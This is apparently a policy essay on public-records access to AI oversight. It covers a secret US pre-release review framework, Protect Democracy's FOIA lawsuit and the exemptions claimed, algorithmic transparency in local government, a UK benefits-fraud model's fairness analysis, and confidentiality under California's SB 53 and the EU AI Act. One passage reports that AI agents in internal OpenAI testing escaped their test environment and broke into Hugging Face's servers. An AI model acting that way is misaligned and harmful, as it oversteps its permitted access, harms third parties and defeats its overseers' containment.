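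When the Department of Transportation weighs a safety rule, it values preventing one death at a little over $13 million. On that scale, the whole $661 million would be worthwhile if it prevented about 50 deaths a year, and the journalists' hypothetical share if it prevented about 12. Those numbers are small compared with how many people drugs, food, cars and drinking water kill each year, so the Act could plausibly prevent that many deaths. But we have no count of deaths prevented for any of the disclosures described so far, and in several cases the records came out after most of the harm had occurred.

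Researchers could get a better answer without much money by drawing a random sample of safety-related requests from agencies' published logs. The sample would have to include requests that produced no results. Researchers could then follow each request for several years to see what the agency released, who used it and whether the regulator did anything differently.

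## Requests about government oversight of AI

In August 2026, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit legal group, asked four federal offices for the government's rules for reviewing advanced AI models before companies release them. It received a refusal within three months, far sooner than most people who ask about a regulator's conduct get an answer. Requesters have had somewhat more success obtaining records on the algorithms that governments use themselves.

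### The voluntary framework

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

The order gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else. The developer and the government also choose "trusted partners" that may use the model early,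 partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order does not authorise a mandatory licence.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, gave companies a reason to doubt how voluntary this was. It sent the AI company Anthropic a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, within ninety minutes. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), nobody had previously used that export-control power to control access to an AI model. BIS lifted the controls on 30 June. By then OpenAI had agreed to limit its newest models to partners the government had vetted.

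On 3 August, a White House official told the news site Axios that the framework was finished but would not say what was in it. The official said that even if things are unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies went to the White House to discuss the framework, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

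Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on those meetings. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) summarises Axios's account, in which the framework leaves out open models. During the 30-day review, the government would hold a closed model in a high-security environment, log all access to it and restrict its use by the company's own employees. Officials from several parts of the administration would share the reviewing.

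### From request to refusal

Protect Democracy filed its requests on 7 August with BIS, the Treasury and two White House offices: the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). It asked for the text of the framework, the names of the companies taking part and the legal authority for it. It requested the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which AI companies and the government coordinate fixes for software flaws.

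The group wanted expedited processing. A 2015 cybersecurity law that protects companies sharing information through GOLD EAGLE was due to expire on 30 September, and Congress was deciding whether to extend it. Developers were also releasing new models every few weeks or months, so the answer to an ordinary request might be out of date by the time it arrived. ONCD replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". BIS and the Treasury missed the ten-day limit for deciding whether to expedite.

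Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, three working days before the first three offices had to answer its requests. Judges have dismissed claims for records filed that early, but the ten-day limit for deciding whether to expedite the requests had already passed, so the claim about expedition was less likely to be dismissed. The group also sought a preliminary injunction. Its proposed order (Protect Democracy, 2026) would have required the agencies to hand over the records, with a Vaughn index of anything withheld, by 30 September.

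OSTP released 132 pages by mid-September, within its deadline. Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that nearly all of the useful content was blacked out. The pages did show, unsurprisingly, that OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, took part in the discussions.

On 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request in a joint status report. The most detailed account of what followed is Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on a small AI news site that links to the government's letter and index. According to the article, the group now wanted the framework's text, the terms of GOLD EAGLE that AI companies had received, the documents identifying trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programmes.

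On 30 October, ONCD answered for all four offices that they had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would withhold them all. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides. That agreement probably set dates without promising particular records, since Protect Democracy's lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, had told Marcus that she expected to agree on a "production schedule".

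The refusal came 84 days after the request. Whitfield had waited much longer for NHTSA's Autosteer data, but he received the data. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the government's claims by 6 November.

### The 30 records

Bot Mutiny's summary of the Vaughn index gives these details:

| Record | Pages | Date in 2026 | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
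| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

The government's best claim for withholding the framework is Exemption 1, which covers classified information. Seven pages on how the review works could easily reveal something about the classified benchmark, such as how capable a model must be before the review applies. The official's remark to Axios doesn't defeat the claim, because courts don't usually treat an anonymous comment to a reporter as an official disclosure. The executive order on classification also lets an agency classify a document after someone has requested it, provided that a senior official takes part and the agency considers that document individually.

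Protect Democracy can reply that the president's order called for a classified benchmark but not a classified framework, and that the White House shared the framework with companies. If the framework was already classified on 4 August, everyone in the meeting who saw it should have had a security clearance. If officials classified it later, they will need to explain why it became dangerous after they had shown it to the industry. A judge who accepted their explanation could still order them to black out the thresholds and release the rest.

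The letter warns of "grave damage to national security", which matches neither the test for secret information ("serious damage") nor the test for top secret information ("exceptionally grave damage"). The mismatch may just be loose drafting.

Exemption 5 looks weaker, because it mainly protects advice given before a decision. The government might argue that the framework was still changing. Forlini's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that the companies had reviewed a "current draft", and The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that one reason given for secrecy was that the document was still evolving. But the White House official had called it complete the day before the meeting. An agency also usually loses the exemption when it shares a document with outsiders who have their own stake in the matter, as AI companies do here.

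The letter also cites the presidential communications privilege. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed his own request for the framework. He told The Daily Signal that ONCD and the agencies carrying out the order "do not have executive privilege". That is too sweeping, since the D.C. Circuit applied the presidential communications privilege in 2025 to plans that agencies had sent to the White House. It would still be odd to apply it to a document meant to tell companies how a programme works.

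For Exemption 3, the government relies on the 2015 cybersecurity law, which requires agencies to withhold any "cyber threat indicator or defensive measure" shared with the government under that law. Roughly, a threat indicator is information that helps identify an attack or a weakness, and a defensive measure is a technique for stopping one. The government might argue that the framework's rules for guarding a model during the review are a defensive measure. But the law protects information that others share with the government, and the government wrote this document itself and shared it with companies. If a developer contributed a passage on security, that passage might qualify, but it's hard to see how all seven pages could.

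The law's expiry shouldn't affect the outcome, because one of its clauses still protects information the government obtained while the law was in force, and all 30 records date from before 30 September.

The government has a much stronger case for withholding the draft order, which dates from nine days before Trump signed the final version. According to the index, the draft includes discussion between ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises the executive branch on the law. Legal advice on an order the president hasn't yet signed is close to the core of what Exemption 5 protects.

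Protect Democracy's best reply is that the government named this draft as the record covering the legal authority for both programmes. Under the *Sears* ruling, officials might lose the privilege if they later adopted the draft's legal reasoning, but the group would need evidence that they had.

Strangely, the government listed nothing more recent on this subject, although the draft predates GOLD EAGLE by seven weeks and the framework by more than two months. The search may have been too narrow, or nobody may have written a later analysis because government lawyers thought that inviting companies to cooperate needs no special authority. The signed order cites only the president's general powers under the Constitution and the law. Relying on those powers is reasonable for a truly voluntary programme, but harder to defend if companies volunteer because they fear another directive like the one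 Anthropic received.

The messages about trusted partners are 27 or so emails and a Commerce Department letter in which officials told AI labs which partners they had cleared for early access. The government says it took the names from confidential customer lists the labs had submitted. This is a good argument for withholding them under Exemption 4, since a customer list is a standard example of commercial information and a rival could use it to poach clients. Thieves could also use a list of everyone with early access to a powerful hacking tool to choose targets.

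The government's list of approved partners records what officials decided, unlike a lab's customer list, which is the lab's own information. The government could release the names it approved and withhold the lab's other customers. To justify withholding the approved names too, its lawyers would probably cite the Boeing 737 MAX case, in which the FAA kept its own comments secret because they would have revealed Boeing's data.

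Exemption 1 is harder to apply to these records, because if officials sent the names by ordinary email, they presumably didn't consider them classified at the time. The government could argue that a full list is classified even though no single name is, which classification rules sometimes allow. That might justify blacking out many names, but hardly all 46 pages. The 2015 law seems to fit worst, because a customer's name doesn't describe an attack or a way to stop one.

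### What outsiders learned from the index

Protect Democracy (2026) asked in its original letters for a Vaughn index of anything withheld. Agencies seldom provide one until someone sues, so the index is probably the most useful thing the lawsuit has produced.

It shows that officials were clearing trusted partners by 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework. They must have made the first of those decisions under earlier rules, or under none. They were still clearing partners on 17 September. The index lists no terms of participation for GOLD EAGLE, although Protect Democracy had asked for any that AI companies received. The companies may have joined without written terms, or the search may have missed the terms.

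None of this is evidence that the government reviewed any model badly. To show that, a requester would need a model's test results, the date officials saw them, and the decision that followed. Protect Democracy didn't ask for test results and said it did not want classified information. It was trying to establish how the system worked, which is usually public knowledge before anyone investigates a regulator. People could learn that the FDA approves drugs, for example, without suing it.

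### Algorithms that governments use

For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), the law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman tested what state records laws could reveal about programmes that predict people's behaviour. They sent 42 requests about six such programmes to public bodies in 23 states. Police used some of the programmes to forecast where crimes would happen, courts to estimate whether a defendant would return for trial, and child welfare offices to decide which families to investigate.

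Only Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, supplied both the algorithm and a substantial account of how its designers had built it. The county used the algorithm to screen calls reporting child abuse or neglect, and it released the full list of factors and their weights. It had commissioned the tool from university researchers and owned it, so no company could block the release.

Some public bodies never answered, and several courts replied that the records law didn't apply to them. Others had signed agreements with the developer that restricted what they could release. Brauneis and Goodman blamed both contractors' claims of trade secrecy and the governments themselves, which had often failed to create useful records or to insist on a right to disclose them when they signed the contract. A city can address these government failures before it buys a system.

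The requests covered well-known programmes, so their results don't show how a typical request would fare. The systems were also simple by today's standards. A reader can make sense of a dozen weighted factors, but a large language model has billions of weights, and no one would learn anything from a list of them. Someone investigating a government's use of such a model would do better to ask for the instructions officials gave it, the tests they ran on it, and samples of its output.

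Records of how agencies use AI may not exist. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that agencies that fail to create these records shield their decisions from oversight. In September 2026, the Democracy Defenders Fund announced a lawsuit that may help settle what the public can see. It represents The War Horse, a nonprofit newsroom that wants to know how senior military officials use generative AI (*DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership's Records*, 2026).

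### A fairness test in Britain

In Britain, the important records were test results. The Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine-learning model to flag possible fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Many applicants need the money quickly because the first regular payment takes about five weeks. Staff review the claims the model flags and make the final decision.

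The Public Law Project, a legal charity, used the UK's Freedom of Information Act to obtain the department's internal "fairness analysis" from February 2024, which The Guardian reported that December. The analysis found a "statistically significant outcome disparity", meaning that the model wrongly selected people from some groups for investigation more often than others. The disparities involved age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department hadn't tested for disparities by race, sex or religion.

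In the summer of 2024, several months after the analysis, the department said publicly that the model raised no "immediate concerns of discrimination". This resembles NHTSA's 40% claim but is worse in one respect, because the department's own analysts had recorded the problem.

The department pointed out in its defence that a human checks every case, so a biased selection doesn't by itself deny anyone money. But a claimant wrongly selected by the model may wait longer for an urgent payment, and staff who know that a computer flagged a claim may look at it more suspiciously. The department also didn't reveal which age groups and nationalities the model over-selected, which makes it difficult for anyone affected to complain.

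The department kept using the model after the disclosure. It judged that continued use was "reasonable and proportionate." In late 2025, Parliament gave the department new powers to fight fraud, including one to make banks look for signs that benefit claimants don't qualify.

### Confidentiality written into the rules

British campaigners could at least ask for the fairness analysis under an ordinary records law. Lawmakers and officials have written confidentiality into several of the newer arrangements for overseeing AI companies:

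| Rules | What stays confidential | What someone must publish |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 | The classified benchmark, and whatever the "nondisclosure requirements" for access to models cover | Nothing about the framework, the partners or the test results |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Companies' reports of critical safety incidents, their assessments of risks from models they use internally, and employees' reports to the state | Large developers' safety frameworks, a report with each new frontier model, and a yearly anonymised summary of incidents |
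| Article 78 of the EU AI Act (2024) | Trade secrets, source code, and information that could harm inspections, legal proceedings or security | Under other articles, summaries of training data, a list of the riskiest general-purpose models, and a database of high-risk systems |

The American arrangements leave the most to officials' discretion. In August 2024, the federal AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models. It voluntarily published some results later that year, jointly with its British counterpart. In a June 2026 letter, Senator Ted Budd asked about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings (U.S. Senate, 2026). If those reports are right, officials cut off the public's main source of information about the tests without changing any law.

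A nondisclosure agreement doesn't override FOIA, because an agency can't sign away its duties under a statute, but it helps an agency withhold records. Since the Supreme Court's 2019 ruling on food stamp data, a company can cite the government's promise of privacy as evidence that its information is confidential.

California's SB 53 exempts reports of critical safety incidents from the state's public records law, so a requester can't get one released by arguing that it is harmless or that the public badly needs to see it. A developer must normally report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or notify an authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

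The office must publish a summary each year, starting in January 2027, without identifying anyone. Since only a handful of companies are large enough to build the most advanced models, even a few details might identify one, so the summary may be very vague. The companies' published documents should be more informative. A company may redact them to protect trade secrets or security, but it must keep the full version for five years and describe what it removed and why. This description is somewhat like the Vaughn index an agency provides when sued under FOIA, except that it is required without a lawsuit.

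Requesters may also be able to get around the state exemption. California can pass incident reports to the federal government. A copy held by a federal agency becomes an agency record, and the agency can't use a state secrecy law to withhold it under Exemption 3. The agency could still claim Exemption 4, but it would have to justify the claim for each report.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires regulators, the outside bodies that certify AI systems, and anyone else involved in applying the Act to keep the information they obtain in that work confidential. But it keeps an exception from EU trade-secrets law for people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest, and it doesn't prevent authorities from exchanging information or issuing warnings.

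People can also request the European Commission's files under the EU's general law on access to documents, which requires the Commission to release commercial information if an overriding public interest requires it. FOIA's Exemption 4 has no such test. The difference may be modest in practice, because EU courts have let the Commission presume that whole categories of investigation files are confidential, and requesters rarely overcome that presumption.

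The EU's public database will leave out some of the AI systems people most want to know about, because police, border and asylum authorities register their systems in a section that only regulators can read.

### How much needs to stay secret

Secrecy is easiest to defend for security flaws. GOLD EAGLE collects software weaknesses that companies haven't yet fixed, and publishing one too early would help criminals use it. Once users have installed the fix, the need for secrecy passes. In July 2026, AI models in internal testing at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About six weeks later, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the incident. Two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis the same day, based on about 1,300 transcripts of what the AI agents had done. This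 shows that a company can explain a serious failure in detail without waiting years, though it doesn't prove that companies will usually be open, because OpenAI chose to invite the two organisations in.

Agencies also have a good argument for withholding the exact threshold at which a model becomes "covered", because a developer who knew it might train a model to score just below it. Trade secrets deserve protection too, especially before a release, when rivals could learn from a leaked test result what a new model can do. Much of that information loses its value once customers can try the model.

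The argument that companies will share less without secrecy should be strong when a review is voluntary, but Anthropic's experience in June gave every developer another reason to cooperate. Secrecy can also discourage companies from taking part. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports a worry that firms left out of the briefings won't volunteer because they don't know enough about what they would be joining.

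The main argument for disclosure is that outsiders have few other ways to check who gets approved and why. Flint's residents could test their own water, and foreign regulators did their own reviews of the 737 MAX. But a hospital that never became a trusted partner can't tell whether officials rejected it, the AI company left it off the list, or nobody thought of it. A developer unhappy with the review may keep quiet to avoid annoying the officials who will review its next model.

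In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argues that the administration has a history of using its regulatory power to set companies against one another and of retaliating against AI companies. Allen works for the group that is suing, and nothing released so far shows favouritism in choosing partners. If there was any, the 28 messages would be an obvious place to look for it.

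Congress is the most plausible alternative check. In August 2026, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) asked the administration to provide, within 30 days, an unclassified explanation of its policy on access to models, and urged it to work with Congress on a public framework. The administration doesn't have to answer a letter from senators, although a committee could follow up with a subpoena.

Neil Chilson, who runs AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, said in The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". That distinction is sensible, and the president's order made much the same one. On that basis, the government would release the seven-page framework, with any thresholds blacked out, and the criteria for choosing partners.

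The partners' names are the hardest part. The government could publish them when a model goes on general release, since early access is worth little to a rival or a thief by then. But some models, likely the most dangerous ones, may never go on general release. For these, a fixed delay of perhaps a year would work better, except for any partner that officials can show would face a real risk of attack.
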